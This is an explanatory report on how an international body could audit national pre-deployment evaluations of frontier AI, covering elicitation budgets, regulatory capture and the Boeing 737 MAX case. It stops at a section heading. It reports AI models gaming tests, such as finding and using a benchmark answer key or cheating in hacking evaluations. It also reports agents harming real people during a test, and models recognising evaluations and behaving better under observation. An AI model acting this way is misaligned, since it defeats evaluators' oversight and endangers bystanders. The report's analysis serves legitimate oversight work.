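# Auditing the quality of national pre-deployment evaluations of frontier AI models

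## National testing of AI models before release, and the idea of auditing it

A pre-deployment evaluation tests an AI model before its developer releases it. Testers look for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or planning a biological attack. They also look for weaknesses in the safeguards, the training and filters meant to stop the model from helping with such things. Developers test their own models, and since 2023 several governments have run tests as well, mostly on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. For some models, testing after release is too late. Chinese developers in particular publish the weights of many of their models (the numbers that make up a trained model) for anyone to download, and *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, warns that such models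 are difficult to control once released.

One government's finding about a model is useful to others, many of which could not repeat the test. Proposals for international certification of AI therefore rely on national testing, which raises the question of how an outside body could tell whether a country's testers are competent and whether they were lenient with a company their government wants to see succeed. No international body audits AI testing, and nobody has yet had to answer this question in practice. Much of the evidence on what such audits can find comes from aviation and finance, where international auditors have examined national regulators for decades. Auditing is difficult because a country can meet every written requirement and still test badly.

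### One test, from access to report

Suppose a government body, the national evaluator, wants to know whether a new model could break into a company's servers without expert help. The developer gives the evaluator access to an unreleased version of the model. The evaluator's staff build forty practice servers, each with a security flaw that the staff know about and a secret line of text that only a successful intruder can read. They connect the model to a command line, give it instructions and let it work for a fixed time. The model solves a server if it returns the secret text.

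The staff then count the solved servers and compare the total with a threshold they set beforehand, say half of the forty. They read the logs to see whether any of the model's failures had a trivial cause, such as a broken tool. They send a report to the developer and perhaps to ministers. The developer may add safeguards, delay the release or go ahead regardless, depending on what the law allows.

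A model's measured success depends heavily on testing choices that the final count does not reveal. Suppose a model breaks into a server on one attempt in twenty. If the staff allow a single attempt, they will almost certainly record a failure. If they allow *k* independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95^*k*, or about 40% for ten attempts and 92% for fifty. These results differ only because of elicitation, the effort that testers make to draw out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, attempts and computing time. An evaluator who allows one attempt can honestly report that the model failed on most servers, but a reader who does not know the number of attempts cannot tell how little that result shows about the model's full ability.

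### Four levels, and four kinds of check

An audited system of national testing would have four levels. The developer trains the model, knows it best and has the most to lose from a bad result. The national evaluator tests the model for a limited time, on terms set by the developer or the law. An international auditor, which does not yet exist for AI, would check the national evaluators' work. The fourth level is the states that rely on the auditor's verdict when deciding whether to admit a product to their markets, sell chips to a country or skip a test of their own.

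Each party in this chain knows less about the model than the one before it. The developer holds the training records, the evaluator has had the model for some weeks, and the auditor would see the evaluator's files plus anything else the evaluator's government permits. A trade ministry in a state that relies on the evaluation has only a certificate. If the evaluator allowed one attempt per server and the auditor confirmed only that a report exists, the ministry is trusting a number that nobody has examined.

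People confuse testing, auditing, accreditation and certification. Testing a model means checking the model itself, for example whether it can break into servers. Auditing a company means checking its conduct, for example whether it guards its model weights and reports incidents as the rules require. A well-run company can still build a dangerous model. Accrediting a laboratory means judging whether its staff can perform a specific kind of test properly. Certifying a country means judging whether it has adequate rules and enforces them.

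*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) describes a forestry system that audits both companies and their auditors. More than forty certification bodies audit firms against the standards of the Forest Stewardship Council, which promotes responsible logging, and a single accreditation body, Assurance Services International, audits those certification bodies. In aviation and shipping, by contrast, United Nations agencies audit states. A check on national AI testing would awkwardly combine the two approaches. The auditor would face a public body backed by a government, as in aviation, but would need to judge whether the tests are any good, as an accreditor does with a laboratory.

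### The International AI Organization

In the same work, Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify jurisdictions and leave firms and projects to their national regulators. A jurisdiction would have to show that it had written the international standards into its law and could enforce them reliably. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a shorter account by three of the same authors, Trager, Kreps and Harack, gives the matching grounds for refusing certification: the state's rules are too lax, or it fails to enforce them. The scheme does not cover military AI.

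Under the proposal, the national law might require a developer to get a licence to build and deploy any model that takes more than a set amount of computation to train, for example, 10^24 arithmetic operations. Firms that train such models would need a licence too, as would data centres above a certain size, perhaps 1,000 advanced chips.

Certified states would enforce the scheme through trade. They would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could refuse to export specialised chips there. The IAIO could also make these bans a condition of certification. Enforcement would then be the default, and a government would have to use political capital to avoid it. This is a clever answer to the usual weakness of international agreements, in which every party waits for another to punish the offender. It also makes a bad verdict more damaging, which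 gives states more reason to look compliant regardless of how they actually test models.

The main reason for the proposal to certify countries, even though the danger comes from firms, is secrecy. International inspectors inside the leading firms would probably learn how those firms train their models, and some governments might use the inspections to learn about a rival's industry. If national agencies do the monitoring instead, they can serve as a "firewall", in the proposal's term. But the same firewall would also separate the auditor from the tests.

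Trager and colleagues expect the IAIO to go beyond counting statutes and assess whether a country's system achieves a defined set of outcomes. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body against money laundering, does something similar with a list of eleven outcomes. But they describe no procedure for finding out whether an evaluation was competent, and they leave open whether the firm or a third party would assess a proposed system's risks. A country could have the licensing law, a well-funded regulator and the power to refuse a licence, and still accept evaluations that give the model one attempt at each of the forty servers. The certification process has no obvious step at which anyone would notice this.

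The IAIO would offer to monitor firms directly in small states that cannot afford their own regulator. According to the proposal, certifying these states might cost less, but one part of the IAIO would then be judging the work of another.

Among the precedents, the International Electrotechnical Commission, which sets standards for electrical goods, deals more directly with test quality. It manages peer reviews among the bodies that assess products. It also forbids countries from duplicating one another's tests, so that nobody can use retesting to obstruct or politicise trade. If an AI regime copied that rule without an exception for the auditor, the auditor could not rerun an evaluation, which is one of the more direct ways to catch a weak one.

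### Who tests now, and with what powers

The proposal rests on the presumption that the leading AI states had begun to regulate, and on a forecast that national licensing and liability regimes were likely to follow within a few years. By late 2026, the American and British governments, which had the most prominent testing bodies, had no licensing regime for frontier models, and the head of the relevant British department was arguing against a national AI law.

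In the United States, a small division of the Commerce Department tests models before release. Until recently it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In May 2026 its parent institute, NIST, announced agreements for pre-deployment evaluations with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The center already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from August 2024 and had since renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. The agreements with these five leading American developers are all voluntary.

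On June 2, 2026, President Trump added a separate process under Executive Order 14409. National security agencies build a classified benchmark of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Developers who take part give the government early access to their models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that this arrangement leaves no outside party with the expertise to catch errors, which is a domestic version of the argument for an auditor. The order gives officials no veto over a release. The law firm Alston & Bird explains in *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) that the order expressly disclaims any authority to create licensing, preclearance or permitting requirements.

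The tests remained voluntary when the administration finalised them in August, according to *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026). A month later, the White House had still not published the framework, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

That autumn, it was unclear even whom the American testers answered to. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff at the center had been asked to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). The center had no permanent head at the time. Some American states have gone further than Washington in legislating. Pillsbury (2026), another law firm, points to California and New York statutes on frontier models, and to a draft federal bill that would temporarily override certain state AI laws.

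Britain's evaluator, the AI Security Institute (AISI), dates from November 2023 and has a strong reputation. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-deployment evaluations, but stress that it has no legal power to make a company hand over a model and depends on developers' goodwill. In November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee said that "AISI is not a regulator". It noted that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access before release, or that anyone will act when the institute and the company disagree about a model's safety. It listed the lack of statutory access and the lack of any power to halt a deployment among ten gaps in British law.

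Ministers have moved to fill part of that gap indirectly, through cybersecurity law. On 19 October 2026 the government tabled an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, with secondary legislation and a consultation with industry to follow (Telecompaper, *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). Smith (2026), in a hostile opinion piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the clause as a broad power to inspect AI companies and require them to test their models, with sanctions for refusal. It would reach foreign developers through their customers, because the developer of a model used by an energy company could count as a critical supplier. Even on that reading, it is a cybersecurity power over suppliers, not a general duty to submit every frontier model for testing. A general AI law looks unlikely for now. The business secretary,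 Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC in December that such a law could cut Britain off from the newest models, according to Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*.

Reynolds's worry points to a gap in the idea of certifying countries. Most of the strongest models come from firms in the United States and China, so much of the work of Britain's institute is on foreign models. A scheme that certifies countries by how they regulate their own developers has no obvious place for a good testing institute in a country with few developers.

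In the European Union, the legal duty to test falls on the developer. The AI Act of 2024 requires companies to evaluate their general-purpose models if those models pose what the Act calls "systemic risk". The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, can demand documents and evaluate a model itself if the documents leave doubts. The Commission can also fine a company and require it to restrict or withdraw a model. The Act as adopted set these enforcement powers to begin in August 2026. These regulatory powers do not amount to a government test of every frontier model before release.

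China also puts a legal duty on the company. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a firm that offers the public a generative AI service that could shape public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. The assessment deals largely with unlawful content, so a Chinese pass and a British finding about hacking ability would cover different things.

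Cavanaugh and Camilleri count bodies similar to the British institute in ten other countries, including France and Japan. Britain helped set up many of these bodies, and some have taken part in tests through an international network of institutes. Such a body can study a model and advise its government without any say over the model's release.

An auditor who applied the IAIO's criteria could pass or fail a jurisdiction without examining the quality of its testing. The United States and Britain might fail because they lack a binding law, while the European Union might pass because it has a statute, even though developers there run the evaluations themselves.

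## What a competent evaluation requires

An auditor who wants to judge the testing as well as the laws around it needs a description of good testing. An evaluation is competent if it measures the risk in question, if the testers make a serious effort to draw out the model's ability, and if repeating it would give much the same result. They must also test the version the developer releases and draw a conclusion that follows from their results. Competence here concerns only whether a team botches the test, which even an honest team can do, and not whether a skilled team shades its verdict to please a minister.

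### Measuring the risk in question

Suppose a government wants to know whether a model would help a novice make a dangerous virus. A multiple-choice virology exam measures the model's knowledge, but a model that scores well might still give a novice very little practical help. To learn whether a novice gets further with the model than with a search engine, testers would need a human uplift test, in which people attempt the work with and without the model.

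A sensible test can also go wrong while it is running. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that Anthropic reported in March 2026, involving its model Claude Opus 4.6 and BrowseComp, a test of web research. The model reasoned that the oddly specific questions were probably from a test, identified which test it was, then found the answer key and used it. Its score was therefore no longer a plain measure of research skill. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. A model that gets the secret text off a practice server through a flaw in the test software scores a success without having broken into anything, so incompetent testing can overstate a danger as well as understate it.

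Making a test more realistic can also make it more dangerous. AISI gave AI agents (models that act through software tools with little supervision) internet access during a hacking evaluation because a real attacker would have it. In a few runs, the agents took action against real people. AISI disclosed the incident in August 2026, paused its riskiest hacking evaluations and tightened its controls on internet access before resuming most testing, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). That was surely the right decision, but a low score from a model with restricted internet access is weaker evidence about what an attacker with unrestricted access could do.

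### How hard the testers try

In a second version of the example with forty practice servers, the threshold is lower, and the rules treat a model as dangerous if it breaks into 20% of them. The model has an 8% chance of breaking into any given server on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. A tester who allows one attempt per server should expect a score of about 8%, while a tester who allows ten should expect 1 − 0.92^10, or about 57%, by the same formula as before.

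One tester reports that the model scores well below the threshold, the other reports that it scores nearly three times the threshold, and both reports are true. The score crosses the threshold well before the tenth attempt, rising from about 15% with two attempts to about 22% with three.

The number of attempts an evaluation should allow depends on the attacker. Someone whose first failure sets off an alarm gets one attempt, while someone who can practise on a copy of the software gets as many as they can pay for. A 20% threshold therefore needs to specify the number of attempts.

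The calculation also assumes that every server is equally hard for the model. If the model could always break into 8% of the servers and never into the others, ten attempts per server would still give a success rate of 8%. Real sets of tasks fall somewhere between these two cases, so an auditor can't use the formula to convert a single-attempt score into a ten-attempt score, and somebody has to run the extra attempts.

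The effects are large enough to matter in real evaluations. For AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular each tested older and newer models on part of their own private collection of hacking tasks. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt (tokens are the fragments of text that models read and write). About 8% of its tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the illustration of a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens that might reach 30% at 50 million, enough to cross the threshold in the example above. It cautions that its samples were too small to determine true success rates.

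A larger AISI study shows that extra computing sometimes improves results very little. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, three successive releases each from Anthropic and OpenAI, on five sets of tasks outside hacking. They ran each task five times with the model told whether each answer it submitted was right, and five times without that feedback. For some of the tests, the computing budgets were far above the usual ones.

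| Test | Subject | Usual budget (tokens, upper end) | Budget in the study | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | Software | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
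| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 (on its own scale) |

The two large gains varied a lot, and FrontierMath contributed only twelve problems. The gains on the software tests were small because published tests already allow large token budgets. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a gain of about 25% on the same two software tests, but it starts from 1 million tokens, near the bottom of the range that published tests use. Either figure alone would mislead a reader about how much the budget matters.

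McFadyen and colleagues studied hacking, which is closer to what governments worry about, using earlier AISI data on ten models and 71 tasks. All ten models were still improving when they reached the 50-million-token limit.

It also matters whether the model gets feedback between attempts. On Humanity's Last Exam, allowing further answers raised the score by 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was right and by 9 points when it was not. A hacker can tell whether an attempt has worked, so a hacking test without such feedback could easily understate the risk. A test without feedback is arguably fairer for medical advice, because a patient may never learn that the first answer was wrong.

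AISI also expresses ability as a time horizon, the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models on its hacking tasks, the estimate rises from about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models gain more from a large token budget, so the trend in time horizons over the past year is about 60% steeper at the larger budget. An evaluator that was competent in 2025 and has kept the same budget since may therefore be missing more of models' ability each year.

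More spending doesn't always raise a model's score, even on security tests. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compares a test of attack skills with a test of defence, in which the model investigates security incidents. Success rose with spending on the attack test, but on the defence test the models with higher spending did not reliably score better, and one model reached the top score at a lower cost than some of its rivals. A note from the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) concludes that the raw score is enough where extra spending hardly changes it, but that the measure has to take spending into account where it changes the score a lot. Otherwise, the score "measures the budget as much as the model", as *CT0* (2026), a paper on a cybersecurity model, puts it.

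Elicitation requires working tools and a review of transcripts as well as computing power. According to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, a trade association's summary of AISI's findings, better access to tools consistently raises scores in the institute's hacking tests. For *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, AISI staff analysed 6,390 test transcripts and found cases where the model had refused to attempt the task or had run into faults with its tools. A tester who doesn't read the transcripts will record both as inability, and the report will understate what the model could do for someone who gets round the refusal or fixes the tool.

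Cost is a weak reason to set a tiny token budget, at least for tasks like those AISI ran in March. With a limit of 50 million tokens, the average run cost around $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. At that average, five runs of each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550. Harder tasks will cost more, since AISI has found that the latest models score even higher with 100 million tokens or more. AISI is now trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether larger budgets still allow a model to solve harder tasks. Auditors could then ask for a specific minimum, although it would change with each new generation of models.

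### Repeatable results from the right version

A government that repeats its own test should get a similar result, because otherwise neither result is reliable, but some variation is unavoidable. If a model has an 8% chance of breaking into each of forty servers, a test that allows one attempt per server will record between one and six break-ins about nine times out of ten, which means scores from 2.5% to 15%. An auditor who finds two testers at opposite ends of that range does not yet have evidence that either did anything wrong.

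In 2025, AISI and other national institutes ran a joint exercise on testing agents that focused on method rather than scores. They had learned from earlier exercises that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes". To repeat such a test, a second team needs the prompts, time limits and scoring rules as well as the name of the benchmark.

The evaluator also has to test the version that the public will get. Developers usually provide a model before it is finished, and the released version may have had further training or different safeguards. AISI tested two versions of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. According to McFadyen and colleagues, the newer one was the first model to solve both of the institute's cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model must carry out a long attack from beginning to end. A government that had tested only the older version and treated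 the result as final would have missed this improvement. Repeating a few of the hardest tasks on the release version would catch a large change with little extra work.

### When a model recognises a test

A model's output depends on everything in its input, including details that a person would ignore. Test questions often have a recognisable style. They may be unusually specific, or come with an unusually tidy set of files and an unfamiliar company name. If developers mostly corrected a model's bad behaviour in situations like these, it may have learned to behave well in them and less well elsewhere. A model could also produce reasoning that good behaviour in tests leads to its release, and act accordingly. Vishwarupe and colleagues say that none of this requires a model to be aware in any philosophical sense. The test setting only has to change what the model does.

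There is a good deal of evidence that models recognize tests. Anthropic examined its models' internal workings and found signs of recognition in about 26% of problems in one coding test and 16% in a test of destructive coding, against less than 1% of real conversations. Models mention it less often. In one set of alignment tests, about 9% of the transcripts from Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being tested. An evaluator who searches the transcripts for phrases like "this looks like a test" will therefore miss much of the recognition.

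An experiment by OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research suggests that recognising a test also changes a model's behaviour. The researchers saw more covert misbehaviour when they suppressed a model's reasoning about whether it was in a test, and less when they introduced such reasoning. Hiding a test is also difficult. In April 2026, AISI put an open-source agent in a sealed environment, and despite countermeasures the agent identified the institute by name and worked out who one of its human operators was.

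Vishwarupe and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that schemes against its users in 5% of test runs and passes because the rules allow 10%. If other evidence indicates that the test setting suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points, the rate in ordinary use is 25%, and the model should have failed.

If results are averaged across test settings and ordinary use, extra runs would not reveal that a model behaves differently in the two. Suppose one model always shows some behaviour in test settings and never in ordinary use, while another shows it half the time in both. Over an equal mix of the two settings, each model averages exactly one half. A tester can tell them apart only by scoring the settings separately, and for some tests, such as a purpose-built attack scenario, a convincing "ordinary use" version may not exist.

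Even a competent evaluator can be misled when a model recognises that it is being tested. If the national evaluator and the auditor use the same recognisable test, they may agree perfectly and both be wrong. A competent evaluator can, however, limit its claims to what the test shows. Breaking into a server during a test shows that a model can break into that server, whether or not it recognised the test, but good behaviour shows only that the model behaves well in similar settings.

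### What counts as passing

Testers can do everything else properly and still draw the wrong conclusion. They are probably most often tempted to treat a low score as proof that a model lacks an ability. AISI points out that if the score was still rising when the testers stopped, it is only a lower bound on the model's ability.

To turn a score into a verdict, the evaluator also needs to know what counts as failing. The law offers little guidance on this. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) read the laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills of nineteen countries and territories and the European Union, none of which hosts a frontier developer by the study's measure. The researchers searched official sources between June and the end of July 2026 and recorded each relevant provision separately, with what it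 requires and whom it binds.

A study of twenty jurisdictions found 136 provisions on evaluating or verifying AI, spread over sixteen of them. Peru, South Africa, Switzerland and Taiwan had none. Six of the 136 were in binding law. Two of those six, one in the EU's AI Act and one in South Korea's Framework Act, apply to the company that built the model, though the study's abstract counts only the EU as placing a binding evaluation duty on developers. Ninety provisions involve self-assessment, and thirty allow for an independent third party (some allow either).

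The important finding for an auditor is that the great majority of provisions specify a kind of test but not the benchmark, the threshold or the result that would count as failure. Safety testing, the most common kind, appears in twenty-one provisions. Human uplift testing, which would have caught the mistake in the virology example, appears in two, one in the EU's code of practice and one in AISI's account of its methods. Tests of whether people can stop or override a system appear in four, all from India or the Australian state of New South Wales.

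Most of the places Schwab and colleagues studied have no official definition of what counts as a pass, so the evaluator would have to supply one and could do so after seeing the score. The study left out the United States, China, and all defence and national security rules, so stricter thresholds may exist in classified rules. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee put the definition of harms and acceptable risks at the top of its list of gaps. In *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), AISI passes on the French testing institute's sensible advice that evaluators should work out, before testing, what decision the results will inform and which results would change it.

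### Auditing without agreed methods

A sceptic can fairly object that all this is too much to expect of an auditor. Accountants can audit accounts because they broadly agree on what proper accounts look like, but AI testers have no such agreement, so an auditor who marks down a country's testing may just prefer one respectable method to another.

The testers themselves supply much of the evidence for this objection. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls the science of measuring AI safety "still relatively immature" in its brief *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*. Britain's AISI warned in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, guidance published on 12 October 2026, that progress in AI had outpaced several of the practices for managing risk and overseeing frontier models. The institute hopes to develop better practice with industry,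 which might later feed into formal standards, and does not seek to make anything compulsory. An auditor could therefore use the guidance as expert opinion, but couldn't fail a country for departing from it.

In the same guidance, AISI observes that some risks now emerge while a developer is still building the model. An agent that attacks real systems during development does its damage before a national evaluator gets access, so even a flawless pre-deployment evaluation would come too late to prevent it.

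Even so, the objection is weaker than it was. In July 2026 the international network of institutes, with members from nine countries and the European Union, completed its first guidance on best practice. It covers how to define a test's purpose, make results comparable and improve elicitation, and what to log. Those topics overlap heavily with the definition of competence above. The network still has more to settle, especially on agents. China is also not a member, so an auditor who applied the guidance to Chinese testing would be using rules that China had no part in writing.

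An auditor could also check for terrible testing today, without a complete theory of good testing. An evaluation is bad by any reasonable standard if the evaluator counts a crashed tool as evidence of safety, declares a model incapable after one short attempt when its score was still climbing, or can't say which version of the model it tested. AISI's checklist for elicitation includes finding and fixing such "egregious failures", along with using tools properly and trying every prompting technique that might improve the model's performance.

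Checking only for gross failures is useful, but it won't settle the close cases. In the example with the 20% threshold, the model passes at about 15% with two attempts per server and fails at about 22% with three. If three attempts are acceptable, two can't be called a gross failure. An evaluator could make a dozen choices like that, on the time limit, prompts, tools and scoring, and defend each one. If they all happened to favour the developer, the model could pass comfortably, and an auditor checking only for gross failures would find nothing wrong.

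## Lenient assessment and regulatory capture

If an evaluator makes twelve defensible choices about how to test a model and all twelve favour the developer, an auditor has reason to be suspicious. Coin tosses would produce that result about once in 4,096 evaluations. But the choices could also reflect a small budget, since fewer attempts and shorter time limits save money. The auditor needs to know whether the team lacks money or skill, or is under pressure to pass the model, because funding and training would only fix the first problem.

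### Four causes and their traces

A lenient assessment understates risk because of a motive or pressure rather than a lack of skill, so even good testers can produce one. One cause is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Testers may adopt a developer's view of its model after years of relying on the company, or because staff move between the company and the testing body. Testers may also favour domestic companies because their government wants those companies to succeed, even if nobody tells them to. In other cases, a minister may tell testers what to find.

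The traces below are inferences from those motives, since no international auditor has yet looked for them in AI testing.

| Cause | Likely trace | What an auditor could mistake it for |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of skill | The same mistakes in tests of every developer's models, including some that exaggerate risk | Capture, if most of the mistakes lower the score |
| Capture by industry | Gentler treatment of companies that work closely with the evaluator, and test plans that soften after the developer comments | Ordinary correction of errors |
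| Protection of national companies | Gentler treatment of domestic models than of similar foreign ones | Capture, if the evaluator's closest partners are all domestic |
| Political instruction | A late change to one verdict, a gap between the testers' draft and the final report, objections from staff | A late correction, or a narrow test plan if the instruction came early |

A long run of low capability scores is weak evidence that an evaluator is being lenient, because several of the easiest mistakes in AI testing, such as overlooking a broken tool, also lower scores. In many other kinds of measurement, incompetent people err in both directions, so consistently low readings suggest a motive. Comparing results across developers helps distinguish incompetence from leniency, because incompetence should affect all of them.

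With the 20% threshold from the earlier example, an evaluator can pass a domestic model and fail an equally able foreign one by giving them different numbers of attempts. If the domestic model gets two attempts per server and the foreign model gets three, the domestic model scores about 15% and the foreign model about 22%.

Either file would look sound by itself, so the auditor would see the problem only by comparing them. The difference in scores is poor evidence, because it is only about three servers out of forty and could easily be due to chance. The difference in the number of attempts is much better evidence, but it could still have an innocent explanation. For example, the evaluator may have tested the foreign model a year later, after getting a bigger computing budget.

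Regulatory capture and national protection are hard to tell apart when an evaluator works closely with companies its own government favours. The American center's agreements are with five American developers, so leniency towards them could have either cause. Britain's institute works largely on foreign models, so leniency there would suggest dependence on the companies more than national protection, although a government may also want to attract foreign investors.

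Political instruction should be the easiest cause of lenient assessment to prove if someone wrote it down. But if an official tells the testers in advance to leave out a certain kind of test, the evaluation records will be consistent and show no late changes. An informal reporting line, such as the one to the White House that former staff of the American center described, isn't evidence of an instruction, but it would make one harder to find.

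### Leniency without a false statement

A team that wants a model to pass can make that more likely without writing anything untrue. It can narrow the question by testing whether the model can break into a server on its own, but not whether the model would help a moderately skilled criminal, who may be the more likely attacker. It can also allow one attempt per server when three would be reasonable.

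The team can also be lenient in choosing the threshold. If the model still scores 22%, the team can argue that the real danger begins at 50%. Most official rules don't specify a number, so nobody could say the team had broken a rule.

Late access also makes it easier for an evaluation team to be lenient. Suppose a developer promised access to a model four weeks before release but provided it only four days before. The team could protest publicly or decline to give a verdict, but instead it truthfully reports that it found no serious risk in the time available. An auditor would find no letter of complaint but couldn't be sure what that meant, because the head of the team may have complained by telephone.

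Finally, the team can choose what to leave out of the summary. For example, if the logs show that the model erased the evidence of its intrusion on three servers, the team could describe this on page 60 but omit it from the two-page summary that ministers will read.

An auditor could find most of this in the full report, the original test plan and the correspondence about access, but an outsider could find almost none of it in the published summary. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of AI companies, points out that public information rarely reveals the exact test conditions or whether somebody softened or withheld a bad finding.

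### The Boeing 737 MAX

In a well-documented case of a respected regulator approving a dangerous product, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the planes crashed shortly after take-off, a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. On both flights, software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) had repeatedly pushed the nose down.

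The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations aviation agency, audited the American aviation system and gave it 91 out of 100, against a global average of 56, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *U.S. Aviation System Shines in ICAO Audit* (2008). The FAA's acting head, Robert Sturgell, said the audit "validates our systems approach to safety".

ICAO's *USOAP Audit of the United States*, a set of slides on how the country prepared for its next audit, gives the exact figure as 91.13%. That score comes from a 2007 audit, and ICAO did not audit the United States again until July 2024, although a recalculation in 2020 changed the score to 90.9%. The 91% was therefore still current when the FAA certified the MAX and when both aircraft crashed. *Rebuilding U.S. Aviation Leadership* (Almond, 2019) still described the United States as well above the global average,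 even as the crashes put its leadership in doubt.

ICAO's auditors can't fairly be blamed for missing MCAS, because Boeing applied to certify the MAX in 2012, five years after the audit. But foreign governments that relied on the score in 2017 were using a ten-year-old judgement of the American system, from which they could learn little about how the FAA had handled this aircraft.

The FAA allows a manufacturer's own employees to approve parts of an aircraft on its behalf. After the 737 MAX crashes, it set up the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel with members from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. The panel reported in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that the FAA had initially delegated the acceptance of about 40% of the project's certification plans to Boeing, and more as the work went on. The FAA at first kept responsibility for the safety documents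 on MCAS, but later delegated those too. Boeing's delegated organisation had about 1,500 people. The FAA office that oversaw it had 45, including 24 engineers, and assigned two technical staff to each Boeing programme.

Boeing originally designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed. During flight testing, it extended the software to low speeds, but the certification plans and some of the safety documents still described the earlier version. FAA staff learned about MCAS in pieces, from documents sent to groups that had little contact with each other. They received only a summary of Boeing's hazard assessment, and received it too late to influence the design. The description of MCAS was also removed from the draft pilot manual during certification, so the FAA board that assesses training needs did not fully know what the software did.

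Some of the assumptions were also generous. Boeing assumed that a pilot would react correctly within four seconds if MCAS went wrong. MCAS moves the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, by 0.27 degrees per second, or only slightly more than one degree in four seconds. Boeing seems to have taken the four seconds from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which fault is coming. The panel found no studies supporting the guidance and cited research in which airline pilots took substantially longer to react.

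A separate check of how the aircraft handles with its stabiliser out of position moved the stabiliser for three seconds at 0.2 degrees per second, a total of 0.6 degrees. At the MCAS rate, the total would have been 0.81 degrees. Like the server team's choice of two attempts over three, these numbers came with a justification and made the aircraft look safer.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* that the FAA and Boeing followed the established certification process, but the FAA still significantly misunderstood MCAS. It did not completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of the software until after the first crash. An audit that only checks whether a process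 was followed could miss such a failure. According to the inspector general's report, as quoted in The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight*, one reason for the misunderstanding was that the FAA relied on Boeing to say which changes from earlier models were significant, and Boeing did not list MCAS among them.

Investigators with far better access than an international auditor would have did not settle on a single cause. The panel described an office with too few experienced engineers, which is a lack of skill or at least of resources. Two other findings are closer to capture: the panel reported signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA, and the inspector general found that the arrangement did not give those employees enough independence.

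The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed the 737 MAX accidents on "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" as well as on Boeing's own engineers and managers. The committee announced the staff's report in *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020). According to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*, the staff also accused Boeing of withholding crucial information from the FAA, and the committee's Republicans called the report partisan.

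Whether the FAA office was overworked, captured or deceived, its files before the crashes could have looked similar, containing the required documents and approvals from Boeing's delegates.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

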